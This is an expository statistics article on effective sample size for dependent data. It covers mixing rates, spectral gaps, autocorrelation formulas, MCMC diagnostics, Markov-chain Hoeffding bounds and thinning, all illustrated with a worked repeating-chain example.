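# Effective sample size for dependent data: how mixing rates reduce the number of independent examples

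## Independent data, Markov chains and PAC guarantees

The effective sample size of dependent observations is the number of independent observations that would serve equally well for a stated purpose. Most of the theory of learning from examples assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, but data that arrive in sequence seldom fit that assumption. Today's temperature resembles yesterday's, a simulation moves from each state to a nearby one, and the words of a text depend on the words before them. Such observations partly repeat one another, so n of them carry less information than n independent draws. The size of the loss depends on how fast the dependence fades as observations get further apart.

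A simple artificial process, the repeating chain, shows how dependence reduces the number of independent examples. The chain starts with an example (an input together with its label) drawn from a continuous distribution π. At each later step, it keeps the last example with probability 0.9 and otherwise draws a fresh one from π. Over n = 10,000 steps, the expected number of distinct examples is 1 + 9,999 × 0.1, or about 1,000, and each fills a run of ten rows on average. One thousand is the natural answer for how many examples a learner has, but it isn't the only defensible one, because the runs have unequal lengths. An average over all 10,000 rows therefore gives some examples far more weight than others, which makes it less accurate than an average over the 1,000 distinct ones.

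Real procedures produce data of this kind. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from complicated distributions, proposes a move at every step and repeats its current value whenever it rejects the proposal (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2004, *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*). The simulations in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (Karagulyan and Alquier, 2026) mix a very slow process with fresh draws in varying proportions. The repeating chain is the limiting case in which the slow process never moves.

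### The guarantee for independent examples

Under a PAC guarantee (short for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's term), the true error of a predictor exceeds its measured error by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data. Let H be a finite class of predictors whose loss on any example lies between 0 and 1. Let R(h) be the true error of predictor h, which is its expected loss on a new example, and let r(h) be its average loss on the n observed examples. The derivation below is from Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021).

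Fix one predictor h and let U_i be its loss on example i. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity exceeds a level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Applied to an exponential, this gives, for any t > 0,

P( R(h) − r(h) > s ) ≤ E[ exp( t Σ (R(h) − U_i) ) ] / exp(tns).

The numerator is the mean of a product with one factor per example. When the examples are independent, this mean equals the product of the factors' means. The losses lie in an interval of length 1, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds each factor's mean by exp(t²/8), and the right-hand side is at most exp(nt²/8 − nts). Setting t = 4s minimizes this bound, giving exp(−2ns²).

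So far the bound covers a single predictor that somebody chose before looking at the data. A learner who picks the predictor with the lowest measured error has used the data to choose, and needs a bound that holds for all of H at once. The union bound supplies it: the probability that at least one predictor breaks its bound is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, |H| exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for s gives

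ε = sqrt( ln(|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

With 100 predictors, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, ε is about 0.0195. It would be 0.0122 for one predictor fixed in advance, so choosing among a hundred increases ε only slightly. The sample size matters more, since the same formula gives 0.0616 with 1,000 independent examples.

The proof uses independence only once, to replace the mean of the product with the product of the means. Markov's inequality and the union bound hold for any data. Suppose that all n examples are copies of the first. The exponent is then tn(R(h) − U_1), and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the mean of the exponential only by exp(t²n²/8). The best choice of t then gives exp(−2s²), which is the bound for a single example. The repeating chain has an effective sample size somewhere between 1 and n, and a theorem about dependent data needs a replacement for the factorisation.

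### How fast a chain approaches its stationary distribution

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the present state. P^k(x, ·) denotes the distribution of the state k steps after state x. A distribution π is stationary if a chain that starts with it keeps it at every later step. A chain can have a stationary distribution without converging to it. Roberts and Rosenthal give the example of a chain that cycles through three states, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. The uniform distribution is stationary, but a chain that starts in state 1 returns there every third step, so its distribution never converges. Ergodic chains have no such cycles and no regions cut off from one another, and their distribution converges to π.

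The usual measure of convergence is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that put all their probability on disjoint sets. After k steps, the repeating chain still holds its initial example x with probability 0.9^k, and otherwise it holds a draw from π. The event "the state is x" therefore has probability 0.9^k for the chain and probability 0 under π, which is continuous. No other event has a larger difference, so the distance is 0.9^k.

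A chain is uniformly ergodic if its distance from π after k steps is at most Cρ^k, with ρ below 1 and one constant C for every starting state. This holds with C = 1 and ρ = 1 − p if, at each step and from any state, the chain has probability at least p of jumping to a draw from one common distribution. Roberts and Rosenthal prove this by running two copies of the chain side by side, one started from a state x and the other from a draw from π. The same coin toss determines whether both copies jump, and when they jump they land on the same draw and stay together from then on. The probability that they have not met after k steps is at most (1 − p)^k, and this probability bounds the distance. The repeating chain has p = 0.1, so ρ = 0.9.

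The mixing time, t_mix, is the smallest number of steps after which the distance is at most 1/4 from every starting state. Since 0.9^13 is 0.254 and 0.9^14 is 0.229, the repeating chain has t_mix = 14. The threshold of 1/4 is a convention, but it has to be below 1/2. Once the worst-case distance has fallen to 1/4, each further block of t_mix steps halves the upper bound on it, first to 1/8 and then to 1/16. Therefore, t_mix is finite exactly when the chain is uniformly ergodic.

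Many ordinary processes fail that test. One is the Gaussian autoregressive process, in which each value is a times the last one plus independent Gaussian noise, with a between −1 and 1. From a starting value x, the mean after k steps is a^k x, so for any k, some starting values are far enough out that the process is still far from its stationary range. With a = 0.9, a start ten times farther away needs about 22 more steps. Because starting values can be arbitrarily far out, no number of steps is enough for all of them, and t_mix is infinite. The process is still geometrically ergodic, meaning that its distance from the stationary distribution after k steps is at most C(x)ρ^k, where ρ < 1 and the constant C(x) may depend on the starting state. *State-discretization of V-geometrically ergodic Markov chains and convergence to the stationary distribution* (2019) treats the autoregressive process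 as a standard example of geometric ergodicity.

Neither geometric nor uniform ergodicity guarantees that a chain mixes fast enough to be useful. Roberts and Rosenthal consider a sampler that takes small random steps to explore the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. This sampler is not geometrically ergodic, but it becomes uniformly ergodic if the tails are cut off at ±10^100, even though no feasible run would show any difference. Its mixing time is then finite but far longer than any data set, so a bound that divides n by t_mix would give an effective sample size below one.

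### Three coefficients of dependence

Total variation distance compares a chain with its stationary distribution. Mixing coefficients compare the past of a process with its future, and they make sense for processes that are not Markov chains. Bradley (2005), in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, defines them through events A that depend on the process up to some time and events B that depend on it from k steps later onwards:

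- α(k) is the largest value of |P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)|, and it never exceeds 1/4.
- β(k) is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of past and future and the distribution they would have if they were independent.
- φ(k) is the largest value of |P(B given A) − P(B)|, over events A of positive probability.

All three coefficients, α(k), β(k) and φ(k), are zero under independence, and 2α(k) ≤ β(k) ≤ φ(k). A process is α-, β- or φ-mixing if the corresponding coefficient tends to 0 as k grows. This makes φ-mixing the strongest condition, and a theorem that assumes only α-mixing covers the most processes.

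For a stationary Markov chain, the coefficients depend only on the two states X_0 and X_k, not on the whole past and future. β(k) is the distance between P^k(x, ·) and π, averaged over starting states x drawn from π, a result that *Stationarity and geometric ergodicity of a class of nonlinear ARCH models* credits to Yu. Davydov. φ(k) is the same distance for the worst starting state, ignoring a set of states of total probability zero. This is why the coefficients correspond to the two kinds of ergodicity. β(k) can be small even if the chain converges slowly from a few rare states, and Bradley records that a stationary chain is geometrically ergodic if and only if β(k) decays exponentially. φ(k) is small only if the chain is close to π after k steps from almost every starting state. For stationary Gaussian sequences φ(k) is always either 0 or 1, so in the autoregressive process with a ≠ 0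 it stays at 1 however far apart the observations are.

In the repeating chain, X_k depends equally strongly on every starting state, so the average over starting states, β(k), and the worst case, φ(k), both equal 0.9^k. The maximum that defines α(k) is reached when A is the event that X_0 falls in a set of probability 1/2 and B is the event that X_k falls in the same set, which gives α(k) = 0.9^k / 4.

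### The spectral gap

The speed of a chain can also be measured by how it acts on the functions one might average along it. For a function f of the state, let Pf(x) be the expected value of f one step after x. The linear operator P leaves constant functions unchanged, so 1 is always an eigenvalue. A chain is reversible if, once stationary, it has the same statistics backwards as forwards. Its spectrum is then real, and the spectral gap is 1 − λ, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue (or, for a continuous spectrum, the upper edge of the spectrum with the eigenvalue 1 removed). A small gap means that some function of the state keeps its value for a long time.

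One step of the repeating chain turns f into 0.9 f plus 0.1 times the mean of f, so a function with mean zero is multiplied by 0.9. Hence λ = 0.9, the gap is 0.1, and the correlation between f(X_0) and f(X_k) is 0.9^k for every f with finite, non-zero variance. The autoregressive process with a = 0.9 is also reversible and has the same gap, because its eigenvalues below 1 are 0.9, 0.81 and the further powers of 0.9.

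| | Repeating chain | Gaussian autoregression, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of states k steps apart | 0.9^k | 0.9^k |
| Spectral gap | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| α(k) | 0.25 × 0.9^k | between 0.16 × 0.9^k and 0.25 × 0.9^k |
| β(k) | 0.9^k | of order 0.9^k |
| φ(k) | 0.9^k | 1 for every k |
| t_mix | 14 | infinite |

The two processes look equally informative if we consider only correlations, and a theorem stated in terms of the spectral gap treats them alike. A theorem stated in terms of t_mix or φ gives a guarantee only for the first. The choice of dependence measure is therefore a substantive assumption about the data.

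On a finite state space the gap and the mixing time do constrain each other. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, cite the inequalities

(1/γ − 1) ln 2 ≤ t_mix ≤ (1/γ) ln(4/π_min),

where π_min is the smallest stationary probability of any state. Their γ is the absolute spectral gap, which also takes account of eigenvalues near −1, but the repeating chain has none. If π is uniform on 1,000 states instead of continuous, the inequalities place t_mix between 6.2 and 83, and the true value is still 14. As the states multiply, π_min goes to zero and the upper limit disappears, which leaves room for a process like the autoregression with a healthy gap and no finite mixing time.

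### Several answers to one question

"Effective sample size" refers to several different numbers, depending on what one wants to match. For estimating the mean of one quantity from all 10,000 rows of the repeating chain, the relevant number is the count of independent draws whose average would have the same variance, which is about 526 by the variance formula for an autocorrelated series. Hsu and colleagues offer the intuition that a chain needs on the order of t_mix steps to produce a draw that behaves as if it were independent of the last one, which suggests about 10,000 / 14, or 714, nearly independent examples. A learner who deletes the duplicates keeps about 1,000 independent examples, more than either figure, and can apply the bound for independent data to them directly. This works only when repeats can be recognised, so it doesn't help with the autoregressive process, where no two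 values coincide.

For a PAC guarantee the thing to match is ε. Given a theorem that promises some ε for dependent data and a finite class, one can invert the independent-data formula:

n_eff = ln(|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

A theorem that guaranteed ε = 0.05 for 100 predictors at δ = 0.05 would thus correspond to about 1,520 independent examples, however many observations the series contained. This number depends on the proof as well as the process, since a looser inequality gives a larger ε and so a smaller n_eff. It also depends on the class of predictors. The simple union bound does not apply to infinite classes, and a common method is to divide the series into blocks and count the blocks.

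All of this depends on a mixing rate. Shalizi (2009), in the online notebook *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data*, observes that much of the field assumes strong mixing conditions, especially β-mixing, and suspects that many results would hold without them. Terrence Adams and Andrew Nobel proved in 2010 that ergodicity alone makes measured errors converge to true errors across any class of finite VC dimension (a measure of how many points the class can label in every possible way). But the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so their theorem gives no effective sample size for any particular n.

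Authors do not always include the constants in the effective sample size. Karagulyan and Alquier define it as n multiplied by the pseudo-spectral gap, a version of the spectral gap that also works for non-reversible chains. Their bound has a leading factor of 8 under the square root where the independent-data bound has 1/2, so the inversion above gives a number at most one-sixteenth of theirs.

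## The average of one autocorrelated series

The oldest effective sample size comes from the variance of a mean. Take a stationary series of n observations with variance σ², and let ρ_k, the autocorrelation at lag k, be the correlation between two observations k steps apart. The variance of the sample mean is the sum of the covariances of all ordered pairs of observations, divided by n². Each observation paired with itself contributes σ². There are n − k pairs at lag k, and each contributes σ²ρ_k twice, once in each order. Therefore

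Var(mean) = (σ²/n²) [ n + 2 Σ (n − k) ρ_k ],

where the sum runs over k from 1 to n − 1. The mean of m independent observations would have variance σ²/m. Equating the two variances and solving for m gives

n_eff = n / ( 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρ_k ).

If the correlations die out long before lag n, the factor 1 − k/n hardly matters and the denominator is approximately 1 + 2 Σ ρ_k. This is the autocorrelation time, which *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains as the number of correlated draws that carry the information of one independent draw. The derivation assumes that the series is stationary and has finite variance, but not that it is Markov or follows a particular distribution. Because the formula assumes stationarity, *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) discards the start of a fluid-dynamics simulation and applies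 the formula to the rest.

### Two papers from 1935

Zięba (2010), in *Effective number of observations and unbiased estimators of variance for autocorrelated data*, traces the variance formula back to a 1935 paper by the geophysicist Julius Bartels. To measure dependence, Bartels took means of h consecutive values and multiplied the variance of those means by h. This product is the same for every h if the data are independent, but for persistent data it rises with h and levels off once the blocks are much longer than the range of the dependence. Bartels divided this final value by the value at h = 1 and called the result the equivalent length of sequences. Dividing n by this length gives n_eff.

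In *Statistical considerations in the analysis of solar oscillation data* (1983), Forbush, Pomerantz and colleagues showed how much the correction can matter. They simulated 150 successive 27-day periods, and the average of these showed an apparent wave. A standard test put the probability of such a pattern arising by chance at 3 in 10^15. The equivalent length was 5.76 periods, so the 150 periods counted as only about 26 independent ones, and the corrected probability was one in three.

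The statistician M. S. Bartlett, also writing in 1935, wanted to test whether two series are correlated with each other. Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing time series correlation significance*, credit him with introducing effective degrees of freedom for this test. For two series whose autocorrelations at lag k are a^k and b^k, he replaced n with n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab). The approximation is poor for short, strongly dependent series. Anděl and Antoch (1998) report in *On Bartlett's test for correlation between time series* that, with 30 observations and a = b = 0.9, it requires a sample correlation of 0.87 for significance at the 5% level, while the simulated threshold is 0.71.

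Bayley and Hammersley treated the general case in 1946, calling the quantity the "effective number of independent observations". Zięba warns that their approximate formulas contain a factor-of-two error. Climatologists were using the phrase "effective sample size" by 1977, and it spread to Markov chain simulation in the 1990s, according to Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019).

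### Autoregressive series

In the autoregressive process with coefficient a, ρ_k = a^k. For a long series, the autocorrelations add up to a/(1 − a), and

n_eff ≈ n (1 − a)/(1 + a).

| a | Autocorrelation time | n_eff for n = 10,000 | n_eff for n = 100, approximate | n_eff for n = 100, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3,333 | 33.3 | 33.8 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 526 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 50 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

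At n = 10,000, the approximate and exact formulas differ by about half an observation. At n = 100 and a = 0.99, the approximation gives an effective sample size of about half an observation, which is impossible because even n identical copies count as one. The first and last values of that series still have a correlation of 0.37, so the factor 1 − k/n can't be dropped. The usual sample variance also underestimates σ² in short series. With a = 0.9 and n = 100, it is on average about a sixth too low, because the observations cluster around their own mean. Zięba gives a correction factor, which depends on n_eff.

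Vats, Flegal and Jones (2015), in *Multivariate Output Analysis for Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, simulated several autoregressive series for 100,000 steps and estimated n_eff from the output. Their estimates averaged 5,432 for a = 0.9 and 33,707 for a = 0.5, compared with 5,263 and 33,333 from the formula.

Observing a process more often in a fixed time increases n_eff only up to a limit. In low-pass-filtered thermal noise from a resistor, readings a time t apart have a correlation of almost exactly exp(−t/T_0). Zięba shows that for a recording of length T, n_eff approaches T/(2T_0) as the readings become denser. With T_0 = 239 milliseconds and T = 286 seconds, 10,000 readings are equivalent to about 598 independent ones, and taking a million readings in the same time would raise that number by less than one.

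### Why the repeating chain gives 526

The repeating chain also has ρ_k = 0.9^k, so its n_eff is 10,000 × 0.1/1.9, or about 526. This is about half the number of distinct examples, entirely because the run lengths are unequal. If example i fills L_i rows, the plain mean gives it weight L_i/n, and for given run lengths the variance of the mean is σ² Σ L_i² / n². With 1,000 runs of exactly ten rows, Σ L_i² would be 100,000 and n_eff would be 1,000. But the run lengths follow a geometric distribution with mean 10 and variance 90, so their mean square is 190. This makes the sum about 190,000 and n_eff 10,000² / 190,000, or 526. Because long runs contain more rows, a row picked at random belongs to a run of average length 19.

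So 526 describes the accuracy of the plain mean, and averaging the distinct examples gives a more accurate estimate from the same rows. The Gaussian autoregression with a = 0.9 has the same autocorrelations, but even the best possible weighting of its 10,000 rows, calculated using the true value of a, raises the exact effective sample size only from 526.8 to 527.3. One therefore cannot tell from the autocorrelations whether another average would be much more accurate than the plain mean.

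Simulations that reweight their draws can lose accuracy in the same way. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of samplers that use equations of motion from physics, warns that a sampler can accept nearly every proposal and still produce an estimate that depends on a few heavily weighted draws.

### One series, several counts

The autocorrelations in the formula are those of the quantity being averaged, so different functions of the same series can have different effective sample sizes. For a reversible chain, a central limit theorem by Kipnis and Varadhan, which Geyer (1992) reviews in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, gives the long-run autocorrelation time of a function as a weighted average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) over the chain's eigenvalues λ. Each weight is the share of the function's variance that belongs to that eigenvalue. The second-largest eigenvalue therefore sets an upper limit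 on the autocorrelation time of any function, which is 19 when the spectral gap is 0.1.

In the repeating chain, every function with mean zero has eigenvalue 0.9, so n_eff is 526 for all of them. In the Gaussian autoregression with a = 0.9, the eigenvalue is 0.9 for the value itself but 0.81 for its squared distance from the mean. The autocorrelation time of the square is therefore 1.81/0.19, or 9.53, and 10,000 observations are equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones for estimating the variance. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) gives the same factor of 9.53 for the correlation between two independent series of this kind, which agrees with Bartlett's formula.

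Negative autocorrelations raise n_eff above n. In an autoregression with a = −0.5, high values tend to precede low ones and their errors cancel, so 10,000 observations are worth 30,000 independent ones for estimating the mean. In an extreme case, the differences between successive independent readings have autocorrelation −1/2 at lag one and zero afterwards. The exact formula then gives n_eff = n², because the sum of the differences equals the last reading minus the first. Vehtari and colleagues find that the samplers in Stan, a widely used statistics program, often produce an n_eff above n for the mean of a nearly Gaussian quantity, but seldom for both its mean and its variance. The autoregression with a = −0.5 shows why, since its squares have positive autocorrelations 0.25^k and the same 10,000 observations are therefore worth only 6,000 for estimating the variance.

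Estimates of extreme values can also need their own effective sample size, because chains often explore the tails of a distribution more slowly than its centre. Vehtari and colleagues therefore calculate n_eff separately for the 5% and 95% quantiles and report the smaller value as the tail effective sample size.

### Estimating n_eff from a simulation

In practice, the autocorrelations are unknown, so one has to estimate them from the series itself. Most methods used for this come from Markov chain Monte Carlo, which runs a chain for a long time to average quantities over its stationary distribution.

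Putting every sample autocorrelation into the formula does not work. Geyer points out that the noise in these estimates does not shrink at long lags, where the true values are close to zero. A sum over a large share of the lags therefore stays noisy no matter how long the series is.

Geyer stops the sum early, using a property of reversible chains. A single autocorrelation at an odd lag may be negative, but the sums of adjacent pairs, ρ_0 + ρ_1, ρ_2 + ρ_3 and so on, are always positive and decreasing. When an estimated pair sum turns negative, noise has exceeded the signal, so the sum ends there. A refinement lowers any estimated pair sum that exceeds an earlier one to the smallest before it, which removes increases caused by noise. In Geyer's test on an autoregression with a = 0.98 and 10,000 steps, where the true n_eff is about 101, the refinement greatly reduced the worst overestimates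 of the variance. *Extrapolation of Tempered Posteriors* (2025) still uses it to estimate the error of its simulations.

*Estimating the Effective Sample Size for an inverse problem in subsurface flows* (2024) reports that the variance of such estimators grew linearly with the length of the run in tests on autoregressive series, and concludes that they may not be statistically consistent. Their relative error still shrinks, however, because n_eff also grows linearly with the length of the run, while the standard error grows only like √n.

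The method of batch means estimates the autocorrelation time without computing autocorrelations. It cuts the series into blocks of equal length, measures the variance of the block means, and multiplies it by the block length, much as Bartels did. Dividing the result by the variance of single observations gives the autocorrelation time. The blocks have to be long compared with the time over which the dependence lasts. If we cut the 10,000 rows of the repeating chain into 100 blocks of 100, the method gives an n_eff of about 580 on average instead of 526. Vats and colleagues cite a result that the best block length grows in proportion to n^(1/3), but this result does not give the constant. With a constant of one, the blocks would have 21 rows and the estimate would be about 880.

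None of these calculations can detect a region the chain has never visited. Vehtari and colleagues therefore recommend running at least four chains from different starting points. Their estimate compares the variance within chains with the variance of all chains pooled. If the chains agree, the combined autocorrelation is an average of their individual autocorrelations. If they have settled in different places, the pooled variance is larger, and the combined autocorrelation stays high at every lag. When chains are stuck around different peaks of a distribution, n_eff is close to the number of peaks found. Vehtari and colleagues advise using the results only if n_eff exceeds 400 and R-hat, the square root of the ratio of pooled to within-chain variance, is below 1.01. They compute both from the ranks of the draws so the diagnostics also work for distributions with infinite variance.

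Geyer had argued for one very long run instead, because many short runs can all miss the same narrow peak and give the same wrong answer. Using several long chains reduces both risks, but agreement between them doesn't prove that they have visited every peak.

When a simulation estimates p means at once, Vats and colleagues use

n_eff = n ( |Λ| / |Σ| )^(1/p),

where |Λ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix of a single draw and |Σ| is the determinant of n times the covariance matrix of the means, for large n. The ratio compares the volumes of two clouds of uncertainty. In their simulation of five autoregressive series, with a equal to 0.9, 0.5 and three times 0.1, the joint figure for 100,000 steps was 55,190, ten times the 5,432 of the slowest series. The larger number is right for the volume of a joint confidence region. But anyone interested in the slowest series alone still has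 only 5,432 effective draws.

Vats and colleagues also derive how many effective draws a given precision requires. Estimating five means with a 95% confidence region and a simulation error of 5% of the natural variability takes 8,605 effective draws. The threshold of 400 is meant only to make the error estimates themselves stable.

### From a variance to a guarantee

A PAC guarantee requires a bound on the probability of a large error, and the variance alone gives only a weak one. Practitioners usually compute error bars from the central limit theorem, by which the mean of a long series is approximately normal with variance σ²/n_eff. But the theorem is asymptotic, so it does not specify how large n must be for the approximation to be accurate enough, especially for rare events.

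Chebyshev's inequality holds for every n. It says that the probability of a mean missing its target by at least s is at most the mean's variance divided by s². A loss between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, so in the repeating chain the variance of a predictor's measured error is at most 1/(4 × 526). With 100 predictors and δ = 0.05, the union bound allows each predictor a failure probability of 0.0005, and Chebyshev's inequality gives ε = 0.97, which is nearly useless. Putting 526 into the formula for independent data would give 0.085, but the derivation of n_eff does not justify that step.

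It can be wrong. Consider a process that, with probability 0.0018, repeats its first example forever and otherwise draws a fresh example at every step. Every autocorrelation equals 0.0018, and at n = 10,000 the exact formula again gives an n_eff of 526. Suppose a predictor errs on half of all examples. With probability 0.0009, the process repeats an example that the predictor gets right, so the measured error is 0 while the true error is 0.5. Since 0.0009 exceeds 0.0005, no valid bound at that level can have an ε below 0.5.

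Having many predictors adds a further difficulty, because each one's loss has its own autocorrelations, and statements that are accurate for single averages may not all hold together. In a model with 51 parameters, Vats and colleagues calculated a separate nominal 90% interval for each mean, and all 51 intervals were correct together in only about 1% of 1,000 simulations. Tail bounds for Markov chains need a stronger assumption than a known variance, such as a positive spectral gap, which excludes the freezing process and limits the dependence of every predictor's loss at once.

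## Choosing among 100 predictors on a Markov chain

For a chain with a positive spectral gap, Hoeffding's inequality survives with a smaller sample size. Suppose the states of the chain are labelled examples, the chain starts from π, and the loss of one fixed predictor h lies between 0 and 1. Then

P( R(h) − r(h) > s ) ≤ exp( −2ns² (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) ).

This is the bound for independent data with n multiplied by (1 − λ)/(1 + λ). León and Perron (2004), in *Optimal Hoeffding bounds for discrete reversible Markov chains*, proved it for finite reversible chains, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. Gillman, Dinwoodie and Lézaud had published weaker exponential bounds in the 1990s. On the repeating chain, León and Perron's exponent is about 2.1 times Lézaud's for small deviations of a predictor that errs half the time.

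*Hoeffding's Inequality for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning* (Fan, Jiang and Sun, 2021) extended the result to infinite state spaces and to non-reversible chains. For non-reversible chains, λ comes from the average of the chain's operator and its time reversal's operator. The paper also proved a version for losses that change from step to step, which needs the absolute spectral gap and can be much looser. In a million random three-state chains, the penalty (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) in this version was on average 7.99 times as large. A fixed predictor has the same loss function at every step, so the tighter version applies.

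By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in H satisfies R(h) ≤ r(h) + ε, where

ε = sqrt( (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) × ln(|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

In the repeating chain, λ = 0.9 and the penalty is 19, so n_eff is 10,000/19, or about 526. With 100 predictors and δ = 0.05, ε rises from about 0.0195 to about 0.085. Getting back to 0.0195 would take 190,000 rows. Chebyshev's inequality gave 0.97 for the same chain, so the assumption of a spectral gap is worth a great deal. (Infinite classes need a different argument, which cuts the series into blocks.)

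### Why the gap controls the exponential moment

The proof for independent data replaced the mean of a product with the product of the means. Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, gives a compact substitute for that step. Let f be minus the predictor's loss, and let M be the operation of multiplying a function by exp(tf). The Markov property turns the exponential moment into an alternating product,

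E[ exp( t Σ f(X_i) ) ] = ⟨1, M P M P ⋯ P M 1⟩,

where the brackets stand for an average over π. With independent data, P replaces every function by its mean, and the product splits into n separate factors. In a dependent chain, P only shrinks the part of a function that differs from its mean, by a factor of λ or less.

Kachaiev therefore writes P as Q^(1/2) K Q^(1/2), where K never increases a function's norm and Q = λI + (1 − λ)Π. Here I is the identity, and Π replaces a function by its mean. Leaving out K can only raise the bound, which is then at most r^n, where r is the norm of the single-step operator M^(1/2) Q M^(1/2). Q is itself the operator of a repeating chain whose probability of a repeat is λ. This comparison, which León and Perron had used earlier, shows that the running example is the worst case among all chains with the same λ.

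The norm r has a simple interpretation in terms of runs. A run of L rows multiplies the exponential by exp(tLf), and a run has length L with probability (1 − λ)λ^(L−1). The growth factor per row is the number r at which these contributions, each divided by r^L, average to exactly one:

(1 − λ) π( e^(tf) / (r − λe^(tf)) ) = 1.

The fraction is a convex function of f. For a given mean, its average is therefore largest when f takes only its two extreme values, as it does for a loss that is always 0 or 1. A short calculation for this two-valued case, followed by Hoeffding's bound for a single factor, gives

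r ≤ exp( tπ(f) + (t²/8)(1 + λ)/(1 − λ) ).

Independent data would give the same expression with t²/8 alone. Markov's inequality with t = 4s(1 − λ)/(1 + λ) then completes the proof.

The loss must be bounded, even though some unbounded losses cause no trouble with independent data. Fan and colleagues show this with a repeating chain whose values are standard Gaussian. The first value fills all n rows with probability λ^(n−1). The sum is then n times a single Gaussian variable, so its variance is n². This event is rare, but it dominates the exponential moment for large t, so no bound with a variance proportional to n can hold.

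### The worst case over all functions

The variance formula also gives 526. The two numbers must agree on the repeating chain, because the variance of every average there is 19 times its value for independent data. A bound on the exponential moment also bounds the variance, because the variance can be recovered from the moment at small t. Fan and colleagues use this to show that no penalty below (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) can hold for all chains. *Concentration from Product Moments via an Additional Element of Randomness*, a 2026 paper on dependent processes, likewise describes the dependence on the gap as asymptotically optimal, even for simple reversible chains.

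On other chains the two counts can differ, because the variance formula uses the eigenvalues that a particular loss involves, whereas the spectral bound uses the second-largest eigenvalue for every loss. For example, in the Gaussian autoregression with a = 0.9, a predictor that errs exactly when the value is above its mean has a loss with an autocorrelation time of about 13.3, so 10,000 rows determine its error rate about as accurately as 750 independent ones. If the predictor instead errs when the value is far from the mean on either side, the count is at least 1,050. The spectral bound gives 526 in both cases, since it covers every predictor, however its errors are distributed.

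Negative correlations also don't raise the effective sample size given by the bound. In the autoregression with a = −0.5, the effective sample size for the mean is 30,000 by the variance formula but 6,000 by the spectral bound. The eigenvalues below 1 are −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on, so the spectral bound uses the second-largest eigenvalue, 0.25. León and Perron report numerical evidence that their bounds fail if one inserts a negative λ.

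As Kachaiev states, the penalty is optimal only when the predictor errs about half the time and the deviation is small. For more accurate predictors, León and Perron give a tighter bound that depends on the true error. If the chosen predictor has a measured error of 0.055 on the repeating chain, the simple bound puts its true error below 0.14 and the tighter one below about 0.10.

Both bounds still hold if λ is replaced by any upper limit on it that is below 1. If all we know is that a reversible chain has t_mix = 14, an inequality that Fan and colleagues quote from Daniel Paulin gives λ ≤ 0.953. Using 0.953 for λ lowers the effective sample size to about 242 and raises ε to 0.125. If nothing is known about λ, it has to be estimated from the data, as in the bound of Karagulyan and Alquier.

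### Starting away from π

A simulation or data stream rarely starts in its stationary distribution π. If no event is more than D times as likely under the starting distribution as under π, the probability of a large error grows by at most a factor of D, so the logarithm in ε becomes ln(D|H|/δ). With D = 10, ε on the repeating chain rises from 0.085 to 0.097.

Fan and colleagues apply this to respondent-driven sampling, a survey method for populations without a membership list, in which participants recruit their acquaintances. If a chain of recruits starts from one person who has about as many contacts as others do, D is proportional to the population size. For a given spectral gap, the required number of participants therefore grows with the logarithm of the population size.

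When the ratio of the two distributions is unbounded but has a finite mean square under π, the theorem still holds with half the exponent, which halves n_eff. Discarding an initial stretch of the chain brings the extra factor in front of the exponential close to 1, but n_eff is still halved.

The repeating chain shows that this can be too pessimistic. If the chain starts from one fixed example, D is infinite and neither version applies. But the chain is exactly stationary after its first fresh draw, and the probability of no fresh draw in 100 steps is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. Discarding the first 100 rows therefore adds 0.00003 to δ, and ε stays at about 0.085.

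### Thinning

A common remedy for dependence is thinning, which keeps every k-th row and discards the rest. The thinned rows form a Markov chain with λ^k in place of λ, so that

n_eff = (n/k) (1 − λ^k)/(1 + λ^k).

For the repeating chain, with 100 predictors and δ = 0.05, the results are as follows.

| k | Rows kept | Correlation of neighbouring rows | n_eff | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.90 | 526 | 0.085 |
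| 5 | 2,000 | 0.59 | 515 | 0.086 |
| 14 | 714 | 0.23 | 448 | 0.092 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.005 | 198 | 0.139 |

Thinning never raises n_eff here. Keeping one row per mixing time leaves 714 rows, but consecutive rows still have a correlation of 0.23, so together they are equivalent to only 448 independent examples. At k = 50 the correlation is almost zero, but more than half of the information is lost. Link and Eaton (2012), in *On thinning of chains in MCMC*, call the practice "often unnecessary and always inefficient" and recommend it only where computer memory is short.

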